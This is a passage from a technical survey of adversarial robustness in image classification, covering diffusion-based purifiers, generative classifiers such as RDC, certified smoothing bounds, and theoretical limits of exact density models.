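Liu and colleagues argued that purified classifiers get most of their robustness from randomness and little from moving inputs toward higher density. They tested this by fixing the random noise and revealing it to the attacker. This does not change the diffusion model, so its outputs should be about as probable as before. If high density were protecting the classifier, knowing the noise should not help the attacker much.

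DiffPure was much less robust when the attacker knew the sampler's noise. Hoang and colleagues quote a robust accuracy of 16.8% for a random sampler with known noise and 5.0% for a sampler that adds noise only at the start. Liu and colleagues measured 62.1% with unknown noise, although clean accuracy also differed somewhat between the tests.

This is strong evidence that DiffPure needs unpredictable noise, but weaker evidence that density is irrelevant. An attacker who knows the noise can fit the perturbation to a single purification path rather than having to make it work on many, which would help even against a purifier with an exact density. The denoiser is also essential, because an ordinary classifier would do badly on images with noise of 43 steps per pixel value.

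The random noise in the denoising stage seems to matter less than it first appeared. In Nie and colleagues' tests, removing it lowered robust accuracy by 31 points. *ADBM* made a similar comparison with a stronger attack and found a drop of 4.6 points, from 45.8% to 41.2%. Most of the original gap probably arose because the earlier attack was too weak against the version with noise.

Liu and colleagues also trained the diffusion model on attacked images. When the attacker knew the noise, this raised accuracy from 5.0% to 39.2% for the sampler that adds noise only at the start, but only from 16.8% to 17.1% for the random sampler. A purifier can therefore resist some attacks without secret noise, but this one learned to do so from adversarial examples, which gives up the advantage of training on clean images alone. ADBM also gives up that advantage, because it trains the diffusion model to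 turn noisy attacked images back into clean ones. It gains 4.4 points over DiffPure on average.

### More noise or none

Defenders have drawn opposite conclusions from these results. Lee and Kim purify each image eight times, adding little noise in the first rounds and more in the last, and average the classifier's outputs over ten runs. Under their own PGD attack on 512 images, this raised robust accuracy from 46.8% to 55.8% for the smaller classifier.

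Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, add more noise in both stages and then correct the image so that it lies in a ring around the input, neither too close nor too far. They conjecture that the extra noise misleads attackers who rely on the diffusion model's estimates. This conjecture is closer to the randomness explanation than to the density one. Their method reached 44.2% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, about two points above the previous best, and takes about one second per image, compared with 47 for the earlier method. However, AutoAttack may be too weak a test, since Lee and Kim found that DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.6% under AutoAttack but 46.8% under PGD with the same kind of gradients.

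Hoang and colleagues try to do without randomness. Their method, PurSAMERE, published in February 2026, uses fixed noise that the attacker is allowed to know. It searches near the received image $x_a$ for a point where the reconstruction error $R$ is low and stays low under small changes $v$:

$$\min_{\|x-x_a\|\le r}\;\max_{\|v\|\le 1.5}\; R(x+v;\sigma)$$

The radius $r$ is between 2 and 3, with pixel values from 0 to 1. At low noise, minimizing $R$ alone amounts to minimizing

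$$\|s(x)\|^2 + 2\operatorname{div} s(x)$$

where $s$ is the score. The squared length is smallest where the slope is zero, and the divergence is negative at a peak, so the search prefers peaks to valleys. Unfortunately, it also prefers sharp peaks to broad ones. In the earlier ripple example, the model's log density curves about 400 times as sharply at a spurious peak as the true log density does at its real one. The sharp peak would therefore look better to the search. Taking the worst value in the neighborhood is meant to prevent this, because a narrow minimum of $R$ has high values close by.

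Hoang and colleagues report 69.1% robust accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images against a 20-step BPDA attack with a budget of 8/255. With 200 steps on 1,000 images, robust accuracy was 67.9%. Clean accuracy drops noticeably, to about 86%. For comparison, they cite 39.2% robust accuracy for the best version of Liu and colleagues' defense with known noise and 42.2% for DiffPure.

This comparison is probably unfair to the other methods. Hoang and colleagues label the competing figures as BPDA results, but those figures come from papers that attacked with full gradients. *ADBM* itself lists 81.4% for DiffPure under BPDA. PurSAMERE avoids the problem of hidden noise, but its white-box tests all use BPDA, which overstated the robustness of every purifier in Lee and Kim's comparison.

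### Combining noise levels

A purifier like PurSAMERE improves the image by following gradients of its own, so a proper attack has to differentiate those gradients again. Common software discards the information needed to do this by default. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) restored the missing derivatives for CLIPure, another purifier of this type, and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a reported 91.1% to 0%.

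Their own defense, TARO, published in May 2026, denoises the image at two or three noise levels. Strong noise gives a coarse version $u_c$ that retains less of the perturbation, and weak noise gives a fine version $u_f$ that retains more detail. With two levels, TARO moves the image toward

$$u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c)$$

and repeats this 20 times. In the main CIFAR-10 tests $\gamma$ is 1.4, so the target lies beyond the fine version and exaggerates the details that the coarse one lacks.

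The results depend strongly on the attack:

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Images | TARO | TARO with a model of perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255, approximate gradients | 512 per trial | 88.3% | 86.9% |
| AutoAttack, full gradients | 128 | 71.1% | 87.5% |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 0.5, approximate gradients | 512 per trial | 69.2% | 88.2% |
| Smooth perturbations | 64, averaged over three trials | – | 90.1% |

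Plain TARO loses 17 points when the attack uses full gradients. In that test it does slightly worse than ScoreOpt, which uses one noise level at a time and kept 74.2%, so there is no sign that combining noise levels helped. Adding a term that makes the denoised versions agree raised TARO's ℓ2 result to 89.0%.

The last column shows results with a second generative model, which is trained on adversarial perturbations and estimates whether the difference between the received and purified images looks like an attack. This version did much better, and its result on smooth perturbations is especially interesting because a DiffPure-style purifier scored 0% in the same test. But it needs example attacks for training, and 64 images is a small sample. The most informative missing test is PGD with full gradients, which *ADBM* used against DiffPure.

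The figures for PurSAMERE and TARO come from their own developers. CLIPure and MimicDiffusion both had reported accuracies above 90% until other researchers attacked them with the complete gradient.

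## Classifying by comparing class densities

A purifier passes its output to an ordinary classifier, which any remaining perturbation can still fool. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) raised this objection to the purifiers of their time in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. Instead of an ordinary classifier, they used a generative one, which compares the densities of the classes directly.

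### Decisions that rest on a few nats

At 2.5 bits per dimension, a CIFAR-10 image has a log-likelihood of about −5,320 nats. Suppose a photograph shows a frog, the only other plausible class is a cat, and the two are equally common. The table gives the log-likelihoods in nats under the true densities and under two inaccurate models:

| | Frog | Cat | Probability of frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| True densities | −5,320 | −5,326 | 99.8% |
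| Both classes 300 nats too high | −5,020 | −5,026 | 99.8% |
| Only the cat class 8 nats too high | −5,320 | −5,318 | 12% |

The 300-nat error cancels when the class densities are compared, but the 8-nat error reverses the decision, even though it is only 0.004 bits per dimension.

A classifier that compares class densities can be very confident even when the image's log-likelihood is only slightly higher under one class than under the others. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) calculate in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* that with $C$ classes, a margin of $\log C + \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$ over every other class is enough to give the top class a probability of at least $1-\delta$. For ten classes and a probability of 99.999%, that margin is 13.8 nats. Log-likelihoods vary much more than that from one photograph to the next, so a defender can't catch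 a wrong label by checking whether the image is improbable under the class the classifier picked.

### Success on digits

Generative classifiers earned their reputation for robustness on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Schott and colleagues trained a separate variational autoencoder for each digit. For a new image, they search each autoencoder for the code $z$ that reproduces the image best, starting from the best of 8,000 random codes. Apart from a constant, the score of class $y$ is

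$$\ell_y(x) = \max_z\left[-\frac{\|G_y(z)-x\|^2}{2\sigma^2} - k(z)\right]$$

where $G_y(z)$ is the image that the code produces, $\sigma$ is a fixed width and $k(z)$ is a penalty for unusual codes. The classifier therefore mostly compares the distances from the image to the nearest 3, the nearest 5 and so on. A small change to the image can change these distances only a little, which let Schott and colleagues prove that no ℓ2 change smaller than 0.69, on average, alters the answer.

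Under attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, the classifier was 80% accurate, compared with 35% for an adversarially trained network and 8% for an ordinary one. Many of the successful attacks produced images that people would also place between two digits. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the classifier's accuracy was only 8%, although a version that first rounds every pixel to black or white reached 77%. A preliminary version for CIFAR-10 classified only 54% of unaltered images correctly.

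### Why photographs are harder

Models trained by likelihood alone usually classify poorly. Fetaya and colleagues attribute this to how few bits a label holds compared with a whole photograph, so training does little to make the log-density difference of a few nats that decides the class accurate. Their class-conditional version of Glow, trained this way on CIFAR-10, classified 56.8% of test images correctly, at 3.47 bits per dimension. Adding a separate classification loss raised the accuracy to 83.2% but worsened the likelihood to 3.54 bits per dimension. That difference is about 215 bits per image, far more than the 3.3 bits that a label holds, so the model classified better but fit the rest of the image worse.

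Fetaya and colleagues then attacked such classifiers combined with a density threshold. One attack, which uses only the model's decisions, starts from an image of another class and moves toward the original. It never succeeded on digits but always succeeded on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of only 0.13, even though the threshold was strict enough to reject 21% of unaltered photographs. A gradient-based attack on the same CIFAR-10 models succeeded at most 6% of the time, so testing with it alone would have made the defense seem highly effective.

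They traced the difference to blends of two images from different classes, which this attack passes through. Blends of two digits usually fell below the threshold, but every blend of two photographs was above it, and on average these blends were more probable than the photographs. This fits the earlier finding that lower contrast raises the likelihood. When the researchers put digits on photographic backgrounds, a model still classified 98% of them correctly, but blends again became more probable than real images. The problem therefore seems to come from variation in a picture that is unrelated to its class.

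An almost perfect density model would not rule out such failures. Fetaya and colleagues prove this with an example in which nearly all inputs of class A lie in a thin shell around a ball, and nearly all inputs of class B lie much further out. A few inputs of both classes fall inside the ball, mostly from A. The model is exact for B but spreads the density of A evenly over the ball and the shell. In many dimensions, almost all of that volume is in the shell, so the model puts almost none of A's probability inside the ball and labels every input there as B. An attacker can push almost any input of class A slightly inward to change its label to B. This also raises the estimated density, so a density threshold would not detect the attack.

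This mistake barely raises the model's average loss. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 holds about $10^{-65}$ of the combined volume of the ball and a surrounding shell 0.05 thick. If one class-A input in a million falls inside the ball, the mistake adds less than 0.0002 nats per image.

Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021), in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, tested whether a better generative model would help. They gave a diffusion model the class label as an extra input and used the probability-flow equation to compute an image's likelihood under each class. The model classified 95.04% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and achieved 3.11 bits per dimension. Both results are better than those of Fetaya and colleagues' flows, so a model can classify well without sacrificing likelihood. The diffusion model also gave blends a lower likelihood than real photographs.

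Zimmermann and colleagues attacked 216 images, although a single gradient computation took about 90 minutes, and the classifier's robust accuracy was still zero at both the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Overly high densities for blended images therefore can't explain this model's failure. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest instead that the distance between pixel values is a meaningful measure of similarity for digits but not for photographs.

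### The Robust Diffusion Classifier

A different way of computing the class likelihoods gives much better results. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, replace each likelihood with its evidence lower bound (ELBO). Their Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC) works as follows:

1. An optional first step moves the image toward higher likelihood, as a purifier does. It makes five updates that lower the denoising error of the model without a class label, and changes no pixel value by more than 8/255.
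2. RDC adds noise $\varepsilon$ to the image at many noise levels $t$. For each class $y$, the network receives the noisy image $x_t$ and the label, and predicts the noise.
3. The average squared error, with a weight $w_t$ for each noise level, gives the score of the class:

$$f_y(x) = -\mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\left[w_t\,\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) - \varepsilon\|^2\right]$$

4. RDC picks the class with the highest score, which is the label that helps most with denoising. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum gives the class probabilities.

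The denoising error depends heavily on the noise sample. Using the same noisy image for every class cancels much of this variation in the comparison, just as an error common to all the densities cancels. Sharing the noise did not help in Chen and colleagues' test, which already averaged over every noise level. Their follow-up, *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024), reports that sharing the noise lets a classifier use as few as eight noise levels without losing accuracy.

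RDC originally made a separate prediction for each of the ten classes at each noise level, which took 9.9 seconds per image. Chen and colleagues reduced this to 1.4 seconds by changing the network's last layer to predict the noise for all classes at once. An adversarially trained classifier takes about 0.01 seconds.

### When the bound can replace the likelihood

Chen and colleagues justify the ELBO by assuming that its gap to the log-likelihood is zero for every class. That is more than a classifier needs. If $d_y(x)$ is the gap for class $y$, and the weights are those of the ELBO, then

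$$\log p_\theta(x \mid y) - \log p_\theta(x \mid y') = f_y(x) - f_{y'}(x) + d_y(x) - d_{y'}(x)$$

so a gap that is the same for both classes cancels. By Li and Yan's score-based density formula, all the gaps are zero if the network knows the true score of each class at every noise level. With a learned score, each gap grows with the squared score error. The replacement is therefore safe if the scores of the competing classes are accurate around the image, or if their errors produce nearly equal gaps. Neither is guaranteed at an image that an attacker has chosen.

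The bound may still be the better choice for a defense. Using only the class ELBOs, without the first step, Chen and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 35.9% at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 77.0% at the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, where Zimmermann and colleagues' classifier scored zero. The two groups used different diffusion models, so this isn't a clean comparison of the formulas. The ELBO may do better because it averages over noise, whereas the probability-flow calculation follows a single path and depends on derivatives of the score.

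Noise and averaging alone are not enough to make the classifier robust; learning to denoise also contributes. When Chen and colleagues trained the all-classes network directly on labels instead of denoising, it classified 82.5% of unaltered test images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%. It also lost the ability to generate images.

### RDC under attack

Chen and colleagues tested the classifiers on 512 CIFAR-10 images with AutoAttack:

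| Classifier | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class ELBOs alone | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% |
| First step, then an ordinary classifier | 87.9% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| RDC | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% |

At the ℓ∞ budget, RDC is about as robust as the best adversarially trained model in Bunzel's collection, which reached 75.28% robust accuracy. On 128 CIFAR-100 images, RDC's robust accuracy was 53.1%, compared with 42.7% for adversarial training.

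The RDC figures come from BPDA, the approximate attack that greatly overstated DiffPure's robustness. Chen and colleagues checked this with other attacks at the ℓ∞ budget:

| Updates in the first step | Attack | RDC's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | BPDA | 75.7% |
| 5 | Attack that also raises the image's likelihood | 77.5% |
| 1 | BPDA | 69.9% |
| 1 | Exact gradients | 69.5% |

With one update, exact gradients fooled RDC on only two more images than BPDA, which is reassuring. Memory limits prevented the same test with five updates, where the approximation could be less accurate. The attack that also raises the likelihood should have been at least as strong as the ordinary one, because one of its three settings gives the likelihood zero weight. Its weaker result suggests the search was not thorough.

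The first step also works partly because it is random. Each update measures the denoising error at a single random noise level. When Chen and colleagues averaged the error over all noise levels, the step optimized the same objective more precisely, but the robust accuracy of an ordinary classifier applied after it fell from 71.7% to 2.3%. The diffusion classifier depended much less on this randomness. In the slower version with separate predictions for each class, robust accuracy fell only from 80.1% to 73.2%, still about twice as high as without the first step.

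Against an attack that smoothly distorts the image, the class ELBOs alone kept 93.55% accuracy, exactly the same as on unaltered images. The attack never succeeded, so it may have been too weak to test the defense. A different search for smooth changes would be a better test. Kassis and colleagues found that it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3%.

Chen and colleagues also calculated that an ideal diffusion classifier would have a robust accuracy of 100%, and took this as evidence that accurate densities make classification robust. But their ideal model is fitted to the test images and their correct labels, so it only has to find the closest stored image. A perfect model of photographs in general would not have that advantage.

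### A guarantee from averaging over noise

Averaging over noise limits how fast any network's score can change. Suppose a network's output lies between 0 and 1, and you average it over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Moving the image by 0.1 shifts the distribution of noisy images by a fifth of a standard deviation, so the old and new distributions still overlap by 92%. The average can therefore change by at most 0.08, even if the unaveraged output jumps between neighboring images.

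The class scores of a diffusion classifier consist of such averages, apart from a term that is the same for every class. In their follow-up, Chen and colleagues use this to limit how much the probability of any class can change when an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$:

$$|p_y(x+\delta) - p_y(x)| \le L\,\|\delta\|_2, \qquad L = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} + \frac{2}{\sqrt{D}}\right)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{w_t}{\sigma_t T}$$

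Here $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the noise at level $t$, $T$ is the number of levels and $D$ is the number of pixel values. If the two most probable classes have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the predicted class cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of $(p_A - p_B)/2L$. This guaranteed distance cannot exceed 0.39 and averaged only 0.156 in practice, because the proof assumes that the probabilities change at the maximum rate over the whole distance.

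Randomized smoothing gives larger guarantees. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes the most common label. If the top class gets at least a share $p_A$ of the votes and every other class at most $p_B$, the answer cannot change within the radius

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and shares of 99% and 1%, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.33 = 0.58$. In the worst case, the boundary between the two classes is a flat surface 2.33 standard deviations from the image, and the attacker must move the image that far to change the majority.

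The votes must come from a classifier that can handle noisy images, so Chen and colleagues derive an ELBO for images that already contain noise. Their best version denoises such an image once without a label. It then adds more noise to the same noisy image, denoises it again with each label, and picks the class whose results are closest to the one produced without a label.

The table gives the share of images, out of 512 per dataset, that the classifier is guaranteed to label correctly at each ℓ2 radius. DensePure, by Xiao and colleagues, combines a diffusion model with an ordinary classifier.

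| Method and data | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier, CIFAR-10 | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |
| DensePure, CIFAR-10 | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| Diffusion classifier, ImageNet64 | 46.3% | 38.3% | 35.2% | 32.8% |

These radii do not cover the usual ℓ∞ budget, which allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. Certification is also extremely slow. With 10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 noise levels and ten classes, the paper's formula gives 100 million network evaluations per image, but the total reported in the paper is ten times higher.

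The guarantee covers only the stability of the answer and does not require the density to be correct. The formula for $R$ contains only the noise level and the vote shares, so it would hold even for a network with random weights. Such a network might give every image the same wrong answer and still receive a large radius. A better density helps indirectly, by making the votes on noisy copies more accurate and more unanimous.

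Smoothing also does not require a generative classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) builds on the simpler combination of a diffusion denoiser and an ordinary classifier. The guarantee does not apply to RDC when its first step is included, so the 75.7% result for that version is only as reliable as the attacks used to test it.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers test generative classifiers on non-adversarial changes to the data. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) finds that diffusion classifiers for images and autoregressive classifiers for text consistently do better than ordinary classifiers when the test data differ from the training data. It argues that generative models rely less on a few convenient features because they have to account for the whole input. This advantage does not guarantee adversarial robustness, since Zimmermann and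 colleagues' classifier handled noisy images relatively well but failed completely under attack.

The evidence on attacks is more limited. *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) finds that leading ordinary classifiers of facial expressions lose much of their accuracy under three standard attacks, so a defense could outperform them and still be weak. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) trains a diffusion classifier on attacked images with their true labels, which may help but gives up the advantage of learning from clean images alone.

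Newer diffusion classifiers are also moving away from the likelihood. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025) experiments with different weights for the noise levels. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) studies bias in a classifier built from the image generator Stable Diffusion 2, and uses only the noisiest fifth of the levels to classify attributes. A sum over selected levels can work well as a score, but it is not a bound on the log-likelihood, so the argument from Bayes' theorem does not justify classifying with it.

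Adversarial training remains the standard approach. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) notes that the competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, all use it. The paper reports that a classifier built on a diffusion model's internal features lost much of its robustness once the attacker averaged gradients over the noise. The paper's own method uses diffusion models only during adversarial training, to supply extra images and features, so the finished classifier runs as fast as an ordinary one.

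## What an exact density would and would not settle

Suppose a defender knew the true density $p(x)$ of photographs exactly, and the density of each class as well. The error $e(x)$ would then be zero everywhere, but only some of the failures described so far would disappear:

| Failure | With exact densities |
|---|---|
| Spurious maxima that trap a purifier | Gone |
| Probability wasted on junk images | Gone |
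| ELBO gaps that differ between classes | Gone |
| Higher density for simple images than for detailed ones | Probably remains |
| A peak of the density on the boundary between two classes | Remains |
| A separate classifier that mislabels probable images | Remains |

An exact density also has limitations that have nothing to do with how anyone estimated it.

### Density depends on the coordinates

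*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) starts from the change-of-variables formula that flows use. An invertible change of coordinates $z = f(x)$ keeps all the information about an image but divides its density $p_X(x)$ by $\left|\det \partial f(x)/\partial x\right|$.

For a single variable, let $f$ be its cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of the data below $x$. Its slope is $p_X(x)$, so the formula divides $p_X(x)$ by itself, and the new density is 1 everywhere. The center of a bell curve and a point far out in its tail now have the same density. For an image, one can apply the same transformation to each pixel value in turn, using its distribution given the earlier values. The transformed images are spread evenly over a cube, so neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can tell them apart.

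Le Lan and Dinh also prove that a suitable change of coordinates can give the inputs almost any ranking by density, even if it changes only one coordinate. Another of their constructions swaps the densities of two chosen points without changing the overall distribution. So knowing that the data follow a Gaussian in the new coordinates, as a flow tries to ensure, wouldn't determine the ranking.

Much milder changes matter too. Cameras usually store brightness as roughly the light intensity raised to the power 1/2.2. If one image of 3,072 values has ten times as much light as another at every pixel, switching from light intensities to stored values raises the brighter image's log density by about 3,860 nats relative to the darker one's, or 1.8 bits per dimension. That is more than the 1.075 bits per dimension that separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images under Glow.

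Density can give odd results even in the original pixel coordinates. In an example by Le Lan and Dinh, nearly all pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark gray. The black pixels are spread over a thousand times as much volume as the white ones, so both have a density of about 0.001. The gray pixels have a density of 0.0001, so a threshold would flag only them, although most people would call the white pixels the outliers.

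### Pixels as the natural coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh conclude from these results that, with unlimited data, an anomaly detector should give the same answer after any continuous, invertible change of coordinates. Reviewers at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, rejected the paper mainly because they disagreed with this principle.

In a commentary on the paper, the machine learning group appliedAI TransferLab agrees with the reviewers and gives an example. Physicists know that a particle's state is spread evenly between 0 and 1, except in one short interval where the density is half as high. Their instrument can only show which of two particles has the higher state, so they record the share of particles below each one. Those shares are spread evenly wherever the interval is, so the physicists can't use them to locate it. A method that gave the same answer in all coordinates would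 fail to find the interval even if the physicists measured the states directly, so the principle that a method should give the same answer in all coordinates is too strong.

The case for using pixel coordinates is stronger for adversarial examples than for anomalies in general, because the attacker's budget is a distance in pixel values. Stored images also have whole-number pixel values, so a model such as PixelCNN gives them probabilities rather than densities, and relabeling the values doesn't change those probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh concede that their construction doesn't carry over directly to discrete inputs, although the choice of rounding still matters.

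This reply settles which density to compute, but not whether a low density indicates an attack. The perturbation budget defines which images count as close to each other, while a density threshold compares unrelated images. If cameras had used a different brightness curve with the same number of brightness levels, the ranking of images by density would have been different.

The quantity that a detector needs is the probability that an input is an attack. If a share $\pi$ of inputs are attacks and $q(x)$ is their density, Bayes' theorem gives

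$$P(\text{attack} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, q(x)}{(1-\pi)\,p(x) + \pi\, q(x)}$$

A change of coordinates multiplies $p$ and $q$ by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. TransferLab notes that people usually justify thresholding $p$ alone by assuming that anomalies are rare, widely spread and mostly separate from normal data. Adversarial examples fit this assumption poorly because they lie very close to real photographs, and the attacker can change $q$ after studying the defense. The formula needs $q$ as well as $p$, so knowing $p$ exactly is not enough.

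Knowing $p$ is enough when an input's true density is zero, because such an input cannot be an ordinary image, and no change of coordinates alters that. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no test of single inputs beats guessing against every possible foreign distribution, even if it uses the exact $p$. But they expect the process behind CIFAR-10 never to produce a house number, so they attribute the high likelihoods of house numbers to estimation error. Le Lan and Dinh are skeptical that house numbers have zero density, because even the slightest Gaussian noise in the data gives every image a nonzero density.

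For adversarial examples, how far the density falls may matter more than whether it reaches zero. The largest perturbation that the 8/255 budget allows is 443 steps long. If photographs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 steps along the perturbation's direction, the log density drops by about 980 nats on average. If the standard deviation is 100 steps, it drops by only about 10 nats, which is far too little to notice among photographs whose log densities differ by thousands. An exact density would therefore expose some attacks that current models miss, but an adaptive attacker would look for directions in which photographs vary widely.

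### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, shows how much a successful detector would achieve. The proof treats the detector and classifier as one system that either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust on an ordinary image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every image within a distance $\epsilon$, either gives the correct label or rejects. From such a system, one can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to $\epsilon/2$:

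1. If the system accepts the input, return its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search within $\epsilon/2$ for any image that it accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$. The search in step 2 always succeeds, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of the perturbed image and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from $x$, so its label must be correct. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

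Step 2 may be infeasible because finding an accepted image within the allowed distance can be intractable for a neural network, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical defense. Tramèr uses it to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. The construction needs no extra training data, and there is no known way to make classifiers more robust just by letting them compute for longer. A claim about a detector that implies a record-breaking classifier therefore deserves as much suspicion as a direct claim to have built one.

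The reported results of 12 out of 14 published detectors implied the existence of classifiers far more robust than the best at the time. For example, one detector's results on CIFAR-10 implied at least 75% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1.45, while the best classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. The 14 also included the kernel density detector that Carlini and Wagner broke, whose results implied 43% robust accuracy, compared with 36% for the best classifier.

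The converse of the theorem is that anyone with a classifier robust up to $\epsilon/2$ can build a detector robust up to $\epsilon$ by rejecting every input that has a differently labeled image within $\epsilon/2$. Results with mathematical guarantees fit this relation closely. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a separately developed detector had 37% at 8/255. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) studies defenders who have the further advantage of seeing all the unlabeled test inputs before they label or reject any of them.

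An exact density would weaken the argument from data, since it would provide as much information as an unlimited number of unlabeled photographs. But the theorem would still apply. Step 2 is a form of purification, like PixelDefend's search for a probable nearby image. If a density threshold protected a classifier against perturbations of up to 8/255, an ideal search for accepted images would protect it up to 4/255 without rejecting anything. Both defenses would fail if the classifier mislabeled an image above the threshold within 8/255 of the original. An exact density would not rule this out, because it does not determine how a separate classifier labels probable images.

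### Adversarial examples with normal density

In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues built a dataset in which adversarial examples are exactly as probable as ordinary inputs. Half of the points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and half over a sphere of radius 1.3. The task is to say which sphere a point is on. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones.

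After each gradient step, the attack moves the point back onto its own sphere, so the point's true label and density never change. The attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. A detector with the exact density could not reject these errors without rejecting every other point on the sphere, and a purifier guided by that density would leave them in place.

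Gilmer and colleagues prove that any classifier with some errors on the inner sphere has this problem. If it mislabels a share $\mu$ of a sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 0.10. Lowering the error rate to one in ten million raises it only to 0.23. The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. Even if all the errors form a single cap around one pole, the cap must reach almost to the equator to cover 1% of the surface.

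The only way to avoid adversarial examples is to make practically no errors, and average performance is a poor guide to that. A simpler network, which computes a weighted sum of 500 squared coordinates, is perfect if every weight is between 0.59 and 1. It learned such weights when it had unlimited training data. When it was trained on a million points, most of its weights were wrong, but it still made no errors on 20 million random points because the wrong weights averaged out. An attacker can cause an error by moving a point along directions where they don't average out. When the network started from perfect weights, further training lowered its average loss but produced adversarial examples within 1,000 steps.

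Exact class densities would solve this task, since each class has zero density on the other class's sphere. The failure comes from the separate classifier, and rejection and purification do not prevent it because both depend on that classifier.

It is unclear how far this applies to photographs. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) extends the bound to other distributions, including Gaussians. But for handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data at an average distance of 6.59 from the data points. An ordinary network with a lower error rate, 0.7%, had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so its vulnerability wasn't an inevitable result of its error rate.

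The spheres are also easy for at least one method. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) links points that are closer together than a threshold slightly above 1.41. Nearly all pairs on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart and nearly all pairs on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, so the inner points form one cluster and the outer points stay isolated. A feature based on these links gives a nearly perfect classifier even under attack.

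*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) searches for realistic images that a generative model produces for one class but a classifier assigns to another. The generative model may have produced an image of the wrong class, but the paper argues, under strong assumptions, that the classifier is more likely to be wrong. These images need not be close to any given photograph, so they don't show how many probable adversarial examples lie within a perturbation limit such as 8/255.

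### Climbing to the wrong class

As described earlier, climbing an exact density can leave an input on the boundary between two equally common classes. If one class is much rarer, the climb can end in the wrong class. Suppose 1% of inputs belong to class A and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, while the other 99% belong to class B and follow a bell curve with mean 4 and the same variance. The combined density has a single peak, close to 4, and rises steadily from A's center to that peak. A purifier that climbs this exact density far enough moves every class A input into B's region, even without an attacker. A classifier that compares the classes directly would put the boundary at 0.85 and label 80% of class A inputs correctly.

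If both classes have their own peaks, an attacker only needs to push the input past the lowest point between them, and the purifier then moves it to the wrong class's peak. That lowest point may not be where one class becomes more probable than the other. Purifiers that weigh density against closeness to the input, as in the formula from Xiao and colleagues, give little protection to a rare kind of image that resembles a common one, however accurate the density is.

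### When the best classifier is vulnerable

A generative classifier with the exact class densities is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other classifier makes fewer errors on ordinary inputs, but it can still be easy to attack.

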